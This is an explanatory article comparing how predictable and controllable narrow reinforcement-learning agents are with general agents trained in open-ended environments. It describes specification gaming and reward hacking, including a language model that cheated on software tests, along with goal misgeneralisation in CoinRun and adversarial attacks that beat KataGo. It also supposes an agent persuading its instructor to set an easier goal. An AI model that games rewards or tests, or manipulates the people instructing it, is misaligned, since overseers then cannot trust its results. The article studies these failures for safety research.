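# Predictability and control of general agents trained in open-ended environments, compared with narrow reinforcement-learning agents

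## What is a narrow agent, and what is a general agent trained in an open-ended environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Its best-known products are narrow agents, which do one task or a small fixed set of tasks, often better than any person. Programs that play chess and Go are the usual examples. Researchers also try to build general agents, which can do many tasks, including ones that were not part of their training. One way to build a general agent is to train it in an open-ended environment, where tasks are so numerous, or so constantly renewed, that no fixed list of them exists.

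The difference matters for safety because it changes what designers know about the agent. Designers can state in one line what a chess program's training rewards, but they can't do this for an agent trained on millions of different tasks. Such an agent may end up with no single goal that its designers gave it. This suggests that general agents are harder to predict, control and interpret, though that depends a good deal on how they are trained.

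### The reinforcement-learning loop

Narrow and general agents learn through the same loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and, during training, returns a reward, which is a number computed by a rule called the reward function. The agent's policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely.

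A move that pays now may cost more later, so training targets a sum of rewards over time. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis at University College London, gives the standard form of this sum, the discounted return from step $t$:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-1} \, r_{t+i}$$

The term $r_{t+i}$ is the reward that arrives $i$ steps after step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts about a third as much. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

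$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all randomness in the environment and in the agent's actions when it follows $\pi$. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings, for example through a camera, has to base its actions on the history of its observations, but its objective is the same.

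### AlphaZero, a narrow agent from a general recipe

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns by playing against itself. For each board position, a neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to simulate continuations and produce better move probabilities than the network's initial ones. After each game, the program scores the result under the game's rules as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then shifts the network's estimate towards that result and its move probabilities towards those from the search.

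The return here is about as simple as it gets in reinforcement learning. Every reward before the final position is zero and nothing is discounted, so the return is just the result of the game. With this return, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 match games against it. In shogi (Japanese chess), it lost eight of 100 games to the champion program Elmo.

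AlphaZero's algorithm is general, but each agent it produces is narrow, and it is the agents' behaviour that people have to predict and control. The same algorithm, with nearly the same settings, learned chess, shogi and Go, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits it with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), from DeepMind, says that AlphaZero could not learn another game without repeating the whole training process, and names this as the limitation that DeepMind's next project set out to overcome.

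### XLand: training on a universe of games

That next project was XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of blocks, ramps and coloured objects, in which DeepMind trained agents on computer-generated games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Each task consists of a world, a game and the other players.

A generator first builds the world by laying tiles on a rectangular grid to make floors at different heights, checking that ramps connect them, and scattering cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player also gets a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

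Next comes the game, which gives every player a goal. XLand builds its goals out of simple yes-or-no conditions on the state of the world: whether one thing is near another, on a certain floor, in a player's sight, or in a player's hold. A goal joins such conditions with "and", "or" and "not". One of Stooke and colleagues' examples has the form

$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

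where each $\phi$ is one condition, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". Spelled out, it could read: hold a purple sphere while being near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. The reward is 1 at every time step at which the goal holds and 0 at every other. An episode lasts 900 steps, about two minutes, and the agent's target is the expected value of

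$$\sum_{t=1}^{900} \gamma^t r_t$$

with $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor as before. This is the same return as in any other reinforcement learning, except that the rule behind $r_t$ changes from task to task.

The agent can cope with a changing rule because it receives the goal as an input. At each step, the network takes in a first-person image, a reading from whatever the agent is holding, and the goal $g$. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or, while acting, its own reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded. AlphaZero's network takes in the board position but no goal, and what counts as winning never varies. Whoever sets up a task for an XLand agent can replace its goal at run time, even in the middle of an episode.

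Then there is the choice of tasks. Most randomly generated tasks are useless for learning, because the agent either masters them at once or never scores. Stooke and colleagues therefore put each candidate task through a filter. The agent plays it ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task goes into training only if

- the agent seldom reaches a high score on it already,
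- the agent very probably does better than the random policy, and
- the random policy does badly.

One possible setting rejects any task on which the agent scores more than 450 of the 900 possible points in any of the ten trials. The thresholds can change during training. A population of agents trains in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and when one agent does better than another, a copy of the better agent replaces the worse one and gets a slightly altered version of the better agent's thresholds. The researchers trained five generations this way, and each new generation started by imitating the best agent of the last. For the first two generations, they used a different reward to get the agents to explore. It rewarded an agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again.

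In that comparison, Stooke and colleagues ranked one agent above another only if it did at least as well at every percentile of their test tasks, from the hardest to the median, and strictly better at one or more, rather than comparing a single average score. In this sense, XLand training has no single objective. Each task has a definite objective, but the designers left open which of these objectives the agent would meet, in what order and how often.

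Worlds of nine by nine tiles have more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts, and the researchers put the number of different two-player games above $10^{37}$. Together these give more than $10^{53}$ combinations, before counting where the objects lie or who the other players are. According to DeepMind, each agent of the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Those tasks make up less than one in $10^{46}$ of the combinations. The counts overstate the variety, though, because two games that differ only in the colour of a sphere count as two, and all $10^{37}$ games are built from a handful of relations between objects, players and floors.

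The final agents scored on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that were not in their training. Scoring is a low bar, since it only requires being in a rewarded state for at least one time step. Hide and seek was also partly familiar, as Stooke and colleagues point out, because the agents had trained on games with the goal "see the other player" against an opponent with a different goal. Still, no reinforcement-learning agent of AlphaZero's type could have attempted these games without new training.

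### What came after, and where language models fit

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new feature was adaptation within a task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA and human players both improved with more tries at 30 hand-written test tasks that AdA had not trained on. Kinetix, which Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and colleagues at Oxford published in 2024, trains agents on tens of millions of generated tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulation. Unlike XLand, it is open-ended in its situations but not in its goals. The machines and obstacles change from task to task, but the agent must always make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one.

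*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a generalist agent for virtual worlds. The agent starts from Gemini, Google's large language model, whereas the XLand agents started from random parameters.

Language-model agents are the closest thing to a general agent that people now use every day. They are large language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of text (pretraining), then usually train it further by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, including programming and mathematics. As in XLand, the agent trains on many tasks, each with its own scoring rule, and receives its goal as an input, which here is an instruction in plain language.

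But language-model agents are not a pure case of open-ended training. Most of what they can do comes from text that people wrote, and they were not trained from scratch on an endless supply of tasks. Their later training may use many environments, but engineers generally build or select these one collection at a time. Findings about language-model agents are therefore evidence about general agents, but only indirect evidence about open-ended training.

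### A definition of open-endedness

So far "open-ended" has meant roughly "too many tasks to list". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise definition, in which a system is open-ended for an observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

In symbols, the system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ over time. An artifact can be anything: a design, a proof, or a snapshot of an agent during training. The observer has watched up to time $t$ and uses what it has seen to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. Novelty is the condition

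$$\forall t, \; \forall T > t, \; \exists T' > T : \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, there is always some artifact further ahead that is harder to predict than the present one. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T, \; \forall t < T, \; \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T : \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

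An observer who has watched for longer, up to $t'$ instead of $t$, predicts the same future artifact better.

Each condition excludes some systems. A television that shows random static is learnable, but it stops being novel soon, once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If somebody keeps switching the set to unrelated channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system meets both conditions also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. The designs are novel but not learnable for a mouse, both novel and learnable for an engineering student, and may not be novel for an alien with vast knowledge of flight.

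The definition requires surprise to keep growing for an observer who has stopped watching, but not to grow without limit. For example, a loss of $1 - t/T$ meets both conditions and never exceeds 1.

The definition of open-endedness also does not match the division between narrow and general agents. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner, as open-ended even though it was narrow. Its artifacts are the successive policies its training produced, which kept beating human experts with moves those experts would hardly have considered, while people who studied its play got better against it. AdA counts too, but only for about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off. Language models trained on a fixed body of data do not count, because an observer who had modelled that data would eventually stop being surprised by their output. Hughes and colleagues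 concede that this last classification is less clear-cut if a model is periodically retrained on new data, and also because a model's output depends on its prompt. Reinforcement learning on newly made tasks should make the classification even less clear-cut.

### Three things people call open-ended

Much confusion comes from using one word for an environment, a search process and an agent.

An open-ended environment, such as XLand, is a supply of tasks, while an open-ended search is a process that keeps producing new and different results instead of converging on one target. POET, one of Hughes and colleagues' examples, is such a search. It evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that have to cross them, and occasionally moves an agent from one course to another. The result is a varied population of specialist agents. An open-ended process can therefore produce narrow agents, just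 as AlphaGo's training did inside a single game with fixed rules.

In its third use, the word describes an agent that sets its own goals. Voyager, which uses a language model to play the building game Minecraft, comes close. The language model lists things to try next, and the system saves successful skills in a library for later use, without changing the network's parameters. XLand agents face endlessly varied tasks, but the goal of each task is given to them.

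Worries about control apply most naturally to agents that set their own goals and to searches with no target that people can adjust. It takes a further argument to extend them to an agent that trained in an open-ended environment but acts on goals people give it.

### Two routes to a capable system

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a related distinction in his essay series *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In the task-based approach, developers train a system separately for each task. Ngo compares this to electricity, a general technology that still needs a specially designed device for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them because it applies what it learned from other tasks. His examples are the GPT language models and humans, who can do mathematics even though their ancestors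 did not evolve by doing it. He expects the second approach to matter most for jobs like running a company, where the work is too varied and the feedback too slow to train a system directly.

AlphaZero is entirely task-based. The XLand agents are mostly generalisation-based, but the two approaches are easy to combine. Stooke and colleagues found that 100 million further steps on a new task, about half an hour of computing, could improve an agent drastically, while agents that started from scratch often learned nothing. Developers of language-model agents also combine the two approaches, relying on generalisation from pretraining and then training hard on the jobs that customers pay for.

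Ngo's distinction helps identify where problems are likely to arise. A task-based system is used in situations that resemble its training, so a developer can test for most of what will happen. A generalisation-based system is useful because it can act in situations it was not trained on, but its behaviour in those situations depends on what it happened to learn.

### Unlike systems make poor comparisons

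AlphaZero and a modern language-model agent differ in many ways besides narrow versus open-ended training. AlphaZero learned from scratch, with a view of the entire board and exact rules for who has won. A language-model agent learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, then has to act on an ambiguous request with only a partial view of somebody's computer. The two also differ in size and capability. If the language-model agent turns out to be more erratic, any of these differences could be the reason.

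A fair test would keep the network, computing budget and pretraining the same and vary only the breadth of the tasks. Roughly similar experiments exist, but they measure skill rather than how easily an observer could predict or correct the agents. Stooke and colleagues removed the task filter from XLand training, kept the other parts constant, and saw the agents' score near the bottom of the task range fall by about 65%. Samvelyan matched agents trained on a changing curriculum of opponents and settings against specialists trained directly on the test track or arena, and compared how well they played.

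The XLand result also shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of training breadth on behavior. Changing the training tasks changed how capable the agents became, and agents of different ability will behave differently even if they have the same goals. A researcher who varies the breadth of training would therefore also have to match the agents for skill, perhaps by stopping the better learner early.

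## Does a narrow reinforcement-learning agent have a built-in goal?

People who expect general agents to be hard to predict often assume that narrow agents are easy to predict. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning helps predict what an agent will do, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely than low-scoring behaviour. Open-ended systems lack such an objective, which in the paper's view makes it harder to foresee whether the results will be safe.

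A common formula puts this idea in numbers:

$$p(\tau \mid R) \propto \exp(R(\tau))$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, $R(\tau)$ is the reward it earns, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". A trajectory that earns one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who knows $R$ can therefore predict a good deal about an agent's behavior without looking inside its network. For example, they can predict that AlphaZero will probably win, though not which moves it will play.

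All of this depends on $R$ describing what the agent steers towards. Sheth and colleagues mention two ways it may not: designers may write a reward function that doesn't match what they want, and an agent may pick up goals that differ from the ones its training rewards.

### Design objective, reward function and learned goal

People use "goal" for three different things. The design objective is what the designers want, the reward function is the rule they write to score the agent during training, and the learned goal is what the trained agent steers towards. A narrow agent would have a built-in goal, one that its designers fixed and that it pursues in every situation, only if all three matched, even in situations that training never covered.

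A reward function can easily differ from what its designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. In the best-known example, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, hoping that it would learn to race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

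Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and language-model agents do it too. Learning the reward function from people instead of writing it by hand is not guaranteed to prevent it. According to *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a learned approximation of what people want may overlook side effects, for example.

The boat is an odd counterexample to Sheth and colleagues' claim, because the agent's behaviour was very predictable from the reward function. The agent circled the lagoon, which earned the most points. The designers knew the reward function but had not worked out which behaviour it would reward most.

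The goal an agent learns can also differ from its reward function, and this is a more serious obstacle to predicting or controlling the agent through that function. Ngo distinguishes what an agent was selected to do well from what it aims for. Insects, for example, maintain complex societies without any concept of a society. He thinks AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 at a professional level, were probably similar. They could be very good at winning without representing what winning is or how their actions lead to it. If he is right, a narrow agent may not have goals in the sense that people do, and "learned goal" is shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour.

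### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

His argument starts from how reward works in training, where it only makes some actions more likely in some situations. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. None of those computations has to involve the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened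 a tendency to seek button presses. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would make it care less about rubbish.

Turner argues that selecting for agents with high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that aim for reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet humans don't pursue it above all else.

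Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Turner doesn't think they apply to agents in the real world, because they require very thorough exploration, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

*Two notions of a goal* (2025) draws a related distinction between a goal as a state that an agent steers towards and a goal as the measure of success that drives learning. If training ends before people start using the agent, only the first kind of goal still guides what it does. The XLand agents are an example, since they don't receive their reward as an input while acting.

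In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued against him that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a forum question prompted by their dispute, asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it.

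AlphaZero has something much closer to a built-in goal than an agent that simply maps images to actions does. Its search favours moves that are likely to lead to a good result, and the game's result is also the reward that trained the network.

Others accept the mechanism but expect reward-seeking anyway. Turner recounts that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward maximisation at a workshop as what trained agents do by default, and still disagreed after Turner sent him the essay. One commenter suspected that the two were discussing different things, Bengio what the training process optimises for and Turner what the finished policy optimises for, though Turner doubted it. Olli Järviniemi, in a review of the essay, agrees that agents don't by definition aim for reward, but he considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely and cites a language model that cheated on software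 tests.

Turner also concedes that broad training might strengthen reward-seeking more than narrow training does. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, the skills for each are useful only some of the time, while attention to reward is useful throughout. He notes that broad training would select equally strongly for agents that just do the rewarded activities, so this is only a possibility. If it did happen, the reward function would be a better guide to the general agent than to the narrow one, contrary to the usual claim.

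### CoinRun: two goals that training cannot tell apart

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether narrow agents learn the goal that their reward function scores. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

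The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent pursuit of the wrong goal in situations that differ from training. It is easy to distinguish from specification gaming by checking the agent's score. The boat scored highly under the rule its designers wrote, while the CoinRun agent scored poorly because it had learned something other than what its reward function correctly specified.

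What it learned is not obvious even now. "Run to the right" fits the behaviour, and so does "run to the wall", so the researchers also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. Each possible goal leads to a different set of predictions:

| Level | If the agent steers towards the coin | If it steers towards the end wall | If it steers to the right | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
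| Coin at the right-hand end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Generally ran to the end |
| End wall that lets the agent through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through in all 114 cases |

The training levels can't separate these goals, however many of them an observer watches. Suppose the observer compares "end of the level" with "coin" after seeing a trajectory $\tau$. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

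$$\frac{p(\text{end} \mid \tau)}{p(\text{coin} \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid \text{end})}{p(\tau \mid \text{coin})} \times \frac{p(\text{end})}{p(\text{coin})}$$

When the coin is at the end, both goals give every trajectory the same reward, so the first factor on the right is 1. After 100,000 levels, the observer's odds are unchanged. The starting odds depend on which goals this kind of network learns most easily, and the reward function contains no information about that.

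Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and put a number on the failure. On 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place, their trained agent got it 59.13% of the time. A dummy policy that ignored the screen and kept moving or jumping to the right got it 55.50% of the time. So an agent trained on nothing but coins beat a policy that was blind to them by less than four percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think that it may owe even this margin to getting stuck or killed less often. (The rates differ a good deal from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.)

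The agent's parts didn't even share a goal. The training method, PPO, trains a policy along with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The policy had learned to go right, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level, and neither had learned to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels. They found that it gave its highest values near the end of the level and that a visible coin made no significant difference. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy continued through it.

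### Is "run to the right" really a goal?

Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test to decide whether a small network that runs to the right should be credited with a goal. They are responding to a doubt that Ngo puts in general form, that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. The test compares how probable a trajectory is if it comes from an agent pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it is if it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to its surroundings without any goal. If the agent explanation fits better and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. If the device explanation fits better, the policy has lost its competence.

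The researchers tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid, with policies they wrote themselves. One policy kept walking to the old location of the goal after the goal had moved, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single path and wandered at random everywhere else. So the distinction can be made precise, but the researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the evidence is the agent's behaviour on a few kinds of altered level.

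### More variety can make the goal clearer

The CoinRun agents had trained on 100,000 levels with varied obstacles, but the problem was that the coin's position didn't vary. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, had similar success by scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. Agents trained this way coped with coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one.

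More varied training doesn't always correct the problem so easily. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Spreading the cheese over a larger region helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another game, agents were rewarded for opening chests with keys, and they trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with more keys than chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, including those they had no use for.

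Designers therefore have to guess which features an agent might confuse with the goal, and sometimes the reward function doesn't determine which feature is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in the reward function favours colour over shape.

These results complicate the worry that broad training leaves an agent's goals unclear. In CoinRun, uniform training left the goal unclear, and adding a little variety of the right kind fixed this. But all these experiments varied the situation while keeping a single reward function, so they don't show what happens when the rewarded goal changes from task to task.

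Another approach is to find the ambiguity after training and ask a person to resolve it. The ACE algorithm of Armstrong and colleagues uses unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two reward functions that both fit the training data. A person picks one, and the agent trains on it for another 100,000 steps. This raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. The paper, from the company Aligned AI, presents the problem as solved. That seems premature, because the agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins and the algorithm is proprietary.

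### Predicting learned goals from training history

If the reward function is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour outside training, the agent's whole training history may be a better one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on agents that learned one goal or two goals in sequence. Each agent moved through small mazes on an eight-by-eight grid. It earned 1 point for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Of the 298 agents, some then trained on a second object, and some trained with a distractor object that earned nothing. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects from a set of 24, which included colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded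 which object the agent reached first.

The agents were fairly consistent in choosing between two unfamiliar objects, though nothing in training had taught them how to. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict the agent's preferences in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

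To predict these preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young describe each agent with just ten numbers, $w$, although its network has 4.8 million parameters. An object's features, meaning its colour and shape, form a vector $\phi$, and its value to the agent is $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The matrix $S$ records how strongly each feature influences learning and how much the agents confuse one feature with another. Faced with objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ first with probability

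$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Their method then simulates training, changing $w$ in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach the training object. Without distractors, this comes close to a single formula:

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2} \, S^{\top}\phi$$

Here $w_0$ is the state before training, $\phi$ describes the training object, and $\tau$ is now a constant that reflects how reliably the agents pursue their goals. The formula raises the training object's value to $1/\tau$ with the smallest change to $w$ that does so. A second training stage applies the formula again, starting from the $w$ that the first stage produced. Earlier preferences persist because the second update leaves much of $w$ unchanged.

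Suppose an agent trained only to reach a red cross is placed in a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond. The reward function doesn't help predict which object the agent will reach first, because each shares one feature with the training goal. With Brown and Young's fitted values, the formulas give probabilities of about 56% that the agent reaches the blue cross first, 12% that it reaches the red diamond first, and 32% that it reaches neither.

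Across all agents, the method picked the preferred object about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79%. Brown and Young calculated both figures on the data they had used to fit the method, but its error was almost as low on training histories they had held out. Accuracy fell to 77% when they gave the method only the last training goal, but only to 87% when they gave it both goals without their order, so knowing the goals mattered much more than knowing their order.

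This is good evidence that behaviour outside training can be predictable, though the means of predicting it differed from the one Sheth and colleagues describe. Brown and Young had to observe many similar agents before they could predict how new ones would behave. They also used one network design, one kind of maze, at most two training stages and a single training run per history. Their method adds up the values of features, which suits goals made of a colour and a shape, but the goals of more capable agents may not break down so neatly.

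### When the goal is right and the skill fails

Even when a reward function is clear, it can be a poor guide to what the agent will do, as happened with Go programs. KataGo is an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero's method and plays far better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to beat it, and the opponent won nearly all its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. Its main strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until too late. The strategy also worked to some extent against other strong Go programs, and human players learned to use it.

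Follow-up work published in 2024 tested three defences. Researchers trained KataGo on positions from the attack, ran repeated rounds in which attacker and defender both learned, and tried a different type of neural network. The defended programs did better against the attacks they had trained on, but newly trained attackers could still beat them.

KataGo seems to misjudge the position while still playing to win, so by the distinction that Langosco and colleagues draw, this looks closer to a failure of capability than to a wrong goal. Either way, an observer who predicts that KataGo will win because it was trained to win will be right in almost every ordinary game but wrong against this opponent.

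The attackers kept the board and rules used in training and changed only the style of play. The reward function is thus a good guide to an agent's behavior in situations that resemble training, but these may cover only part of the task. In other situations, an observer also needs to know which of the goals that fit the training data the agent learned, and whether it can still perform well. Narrow agents are easier to predict mostly because people can often limit their use to familiar situations.

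## Why might open-ended training leave an agent without a fixed goal?

The CoinRun agents trained on a single reward function, yet it was still unclear what goal they had learned. In open-ended training, the rewarded goal can change between tasks, so the agent may not have a fixed goal. Four separate arguments support this: the agent receives its goal as an input, its training incentives are only indirectly related to what the designers want, it learns by modelling the world instead of pursuing a task, or it chooses its own goals.

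The arguments apply to different systems and don't all support the same conclusion. Neither an XLand agent nor a human has a built-in goal, but their situations are nearly opposite for someone trying to control them. The agent always has some goal, but people can replace it at any time. Humans have goals that no designer chose, and many of those goals last a lifetime.

### The goal is an input

An XLand agent receives its goal as an input, so its network only needs to learn how to pursue goals, without committing to any one of them. This assumes that the agent keeps using that input and doesn't settle into a routine at the start of an episode.

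Stooke and colleagues tested this by changing the goal in the middle of an episode, which had never happened in training. They used 500 test tasks with single-condition goals and had the other players stand idle. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, which didn't count toward its score, and then a different goal for 900 steps, the length of a normal episode. For comparison, they ran the same tasks but wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun.

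The agent scored almost exactly as well with its memory as without it. If it had kept pursuing the old goal, it would have scored worse with its memory. The old goal could still have interfered a little, since remembering the layout of the world should have helped the agent and could have hidden the effect. The test was also easy, with simple goals and no opposition, but the result is good evidence that the agents did not keep pursuing the goal they started with.

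One could object that these agents do have a fixed goal, which is to do what the input says. On paper, this is right. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) shows how to rewrite a problem with many goals as an ordinary one with a single reward function. The trick is to treat the goal $g$ as part of the state, so that the agent is no longer in state $s$ but in state $(s,g)$:

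$$R^*\big((s,g),a,(s',g)\big) = R\big((s,a,s'),g\big)$$

$$T^*\big((s',g)\mid(s,g),a\big) = T(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $s'$ is the next state, $R$ is the reward for that step under goal $g$, and $T$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. The starred symbols are their counterparts in the rewritten problem. In XLand, $R^*$ would be 1 if the state satisfies the goal in the input and 0 otherwise. This rule is as fixed as AlphaZero's reward for winning.

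But this fixed goal is nearly useless for prediction on its own. An observer who knows that XLand's training rewards satisfying the current goal can't predict much until they also know what that goal is. They can then predict the agent about as well as they could predict a narrow agent like AlphaZero from what its training rewards. So an agent with a goal input is not necessarily less predictable, as long as the observer can see the input.

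The rewriting also assumes that the agent's actions can't change its goal, since $g$ stays the same between states. This holds in XLand, but a language-model agent can talk to the person who gives it instructions. Persuading that person to ask for something easier would help an agent that aims to satisfy whatever goal is in the input, but not one that aims to carry out its current instruction. If the goal never depends on the agent's actions during training, both agents earn the same reward, so training doesn't determine which one the designers get. The CoinRun levels left the same kind of ambiguity between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

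With many goals, designers also have to decide how much each one counts. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) writes the objective as an average over goals:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)} \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t,a_t,g)\right]$$

The new term is $p(g)$, the probability that training draws goal $g$. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 at finding objects and 0.3 at hiding, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. If both goals are equally common, the better finder has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. If four out of five tasks are about hiding, the better hider has the higher average, 0.58 against 0.42. XLand's task filter kept changing this mix, so even the average was not fixed. The mix affects what real agents become good at because their capacity is limited, whereas a perfect agent would be best under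 any mix.

The weak point of this argument is the inference that an agent has nothing fixed about it because its goal varies. The rule that connects its input to its behaviour stays the same, and habits that were useful for most goals in training may also persist.

### The incentives are indirect

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, note that designers specify little in an open-ended search. They set up conditions that they hope will lead to something valuable, whereas in what the paper calls directed search, they write down an objective that closely matches what they want. This makes the designers of an open-ended search more like regulators of an economy than designers of a product.

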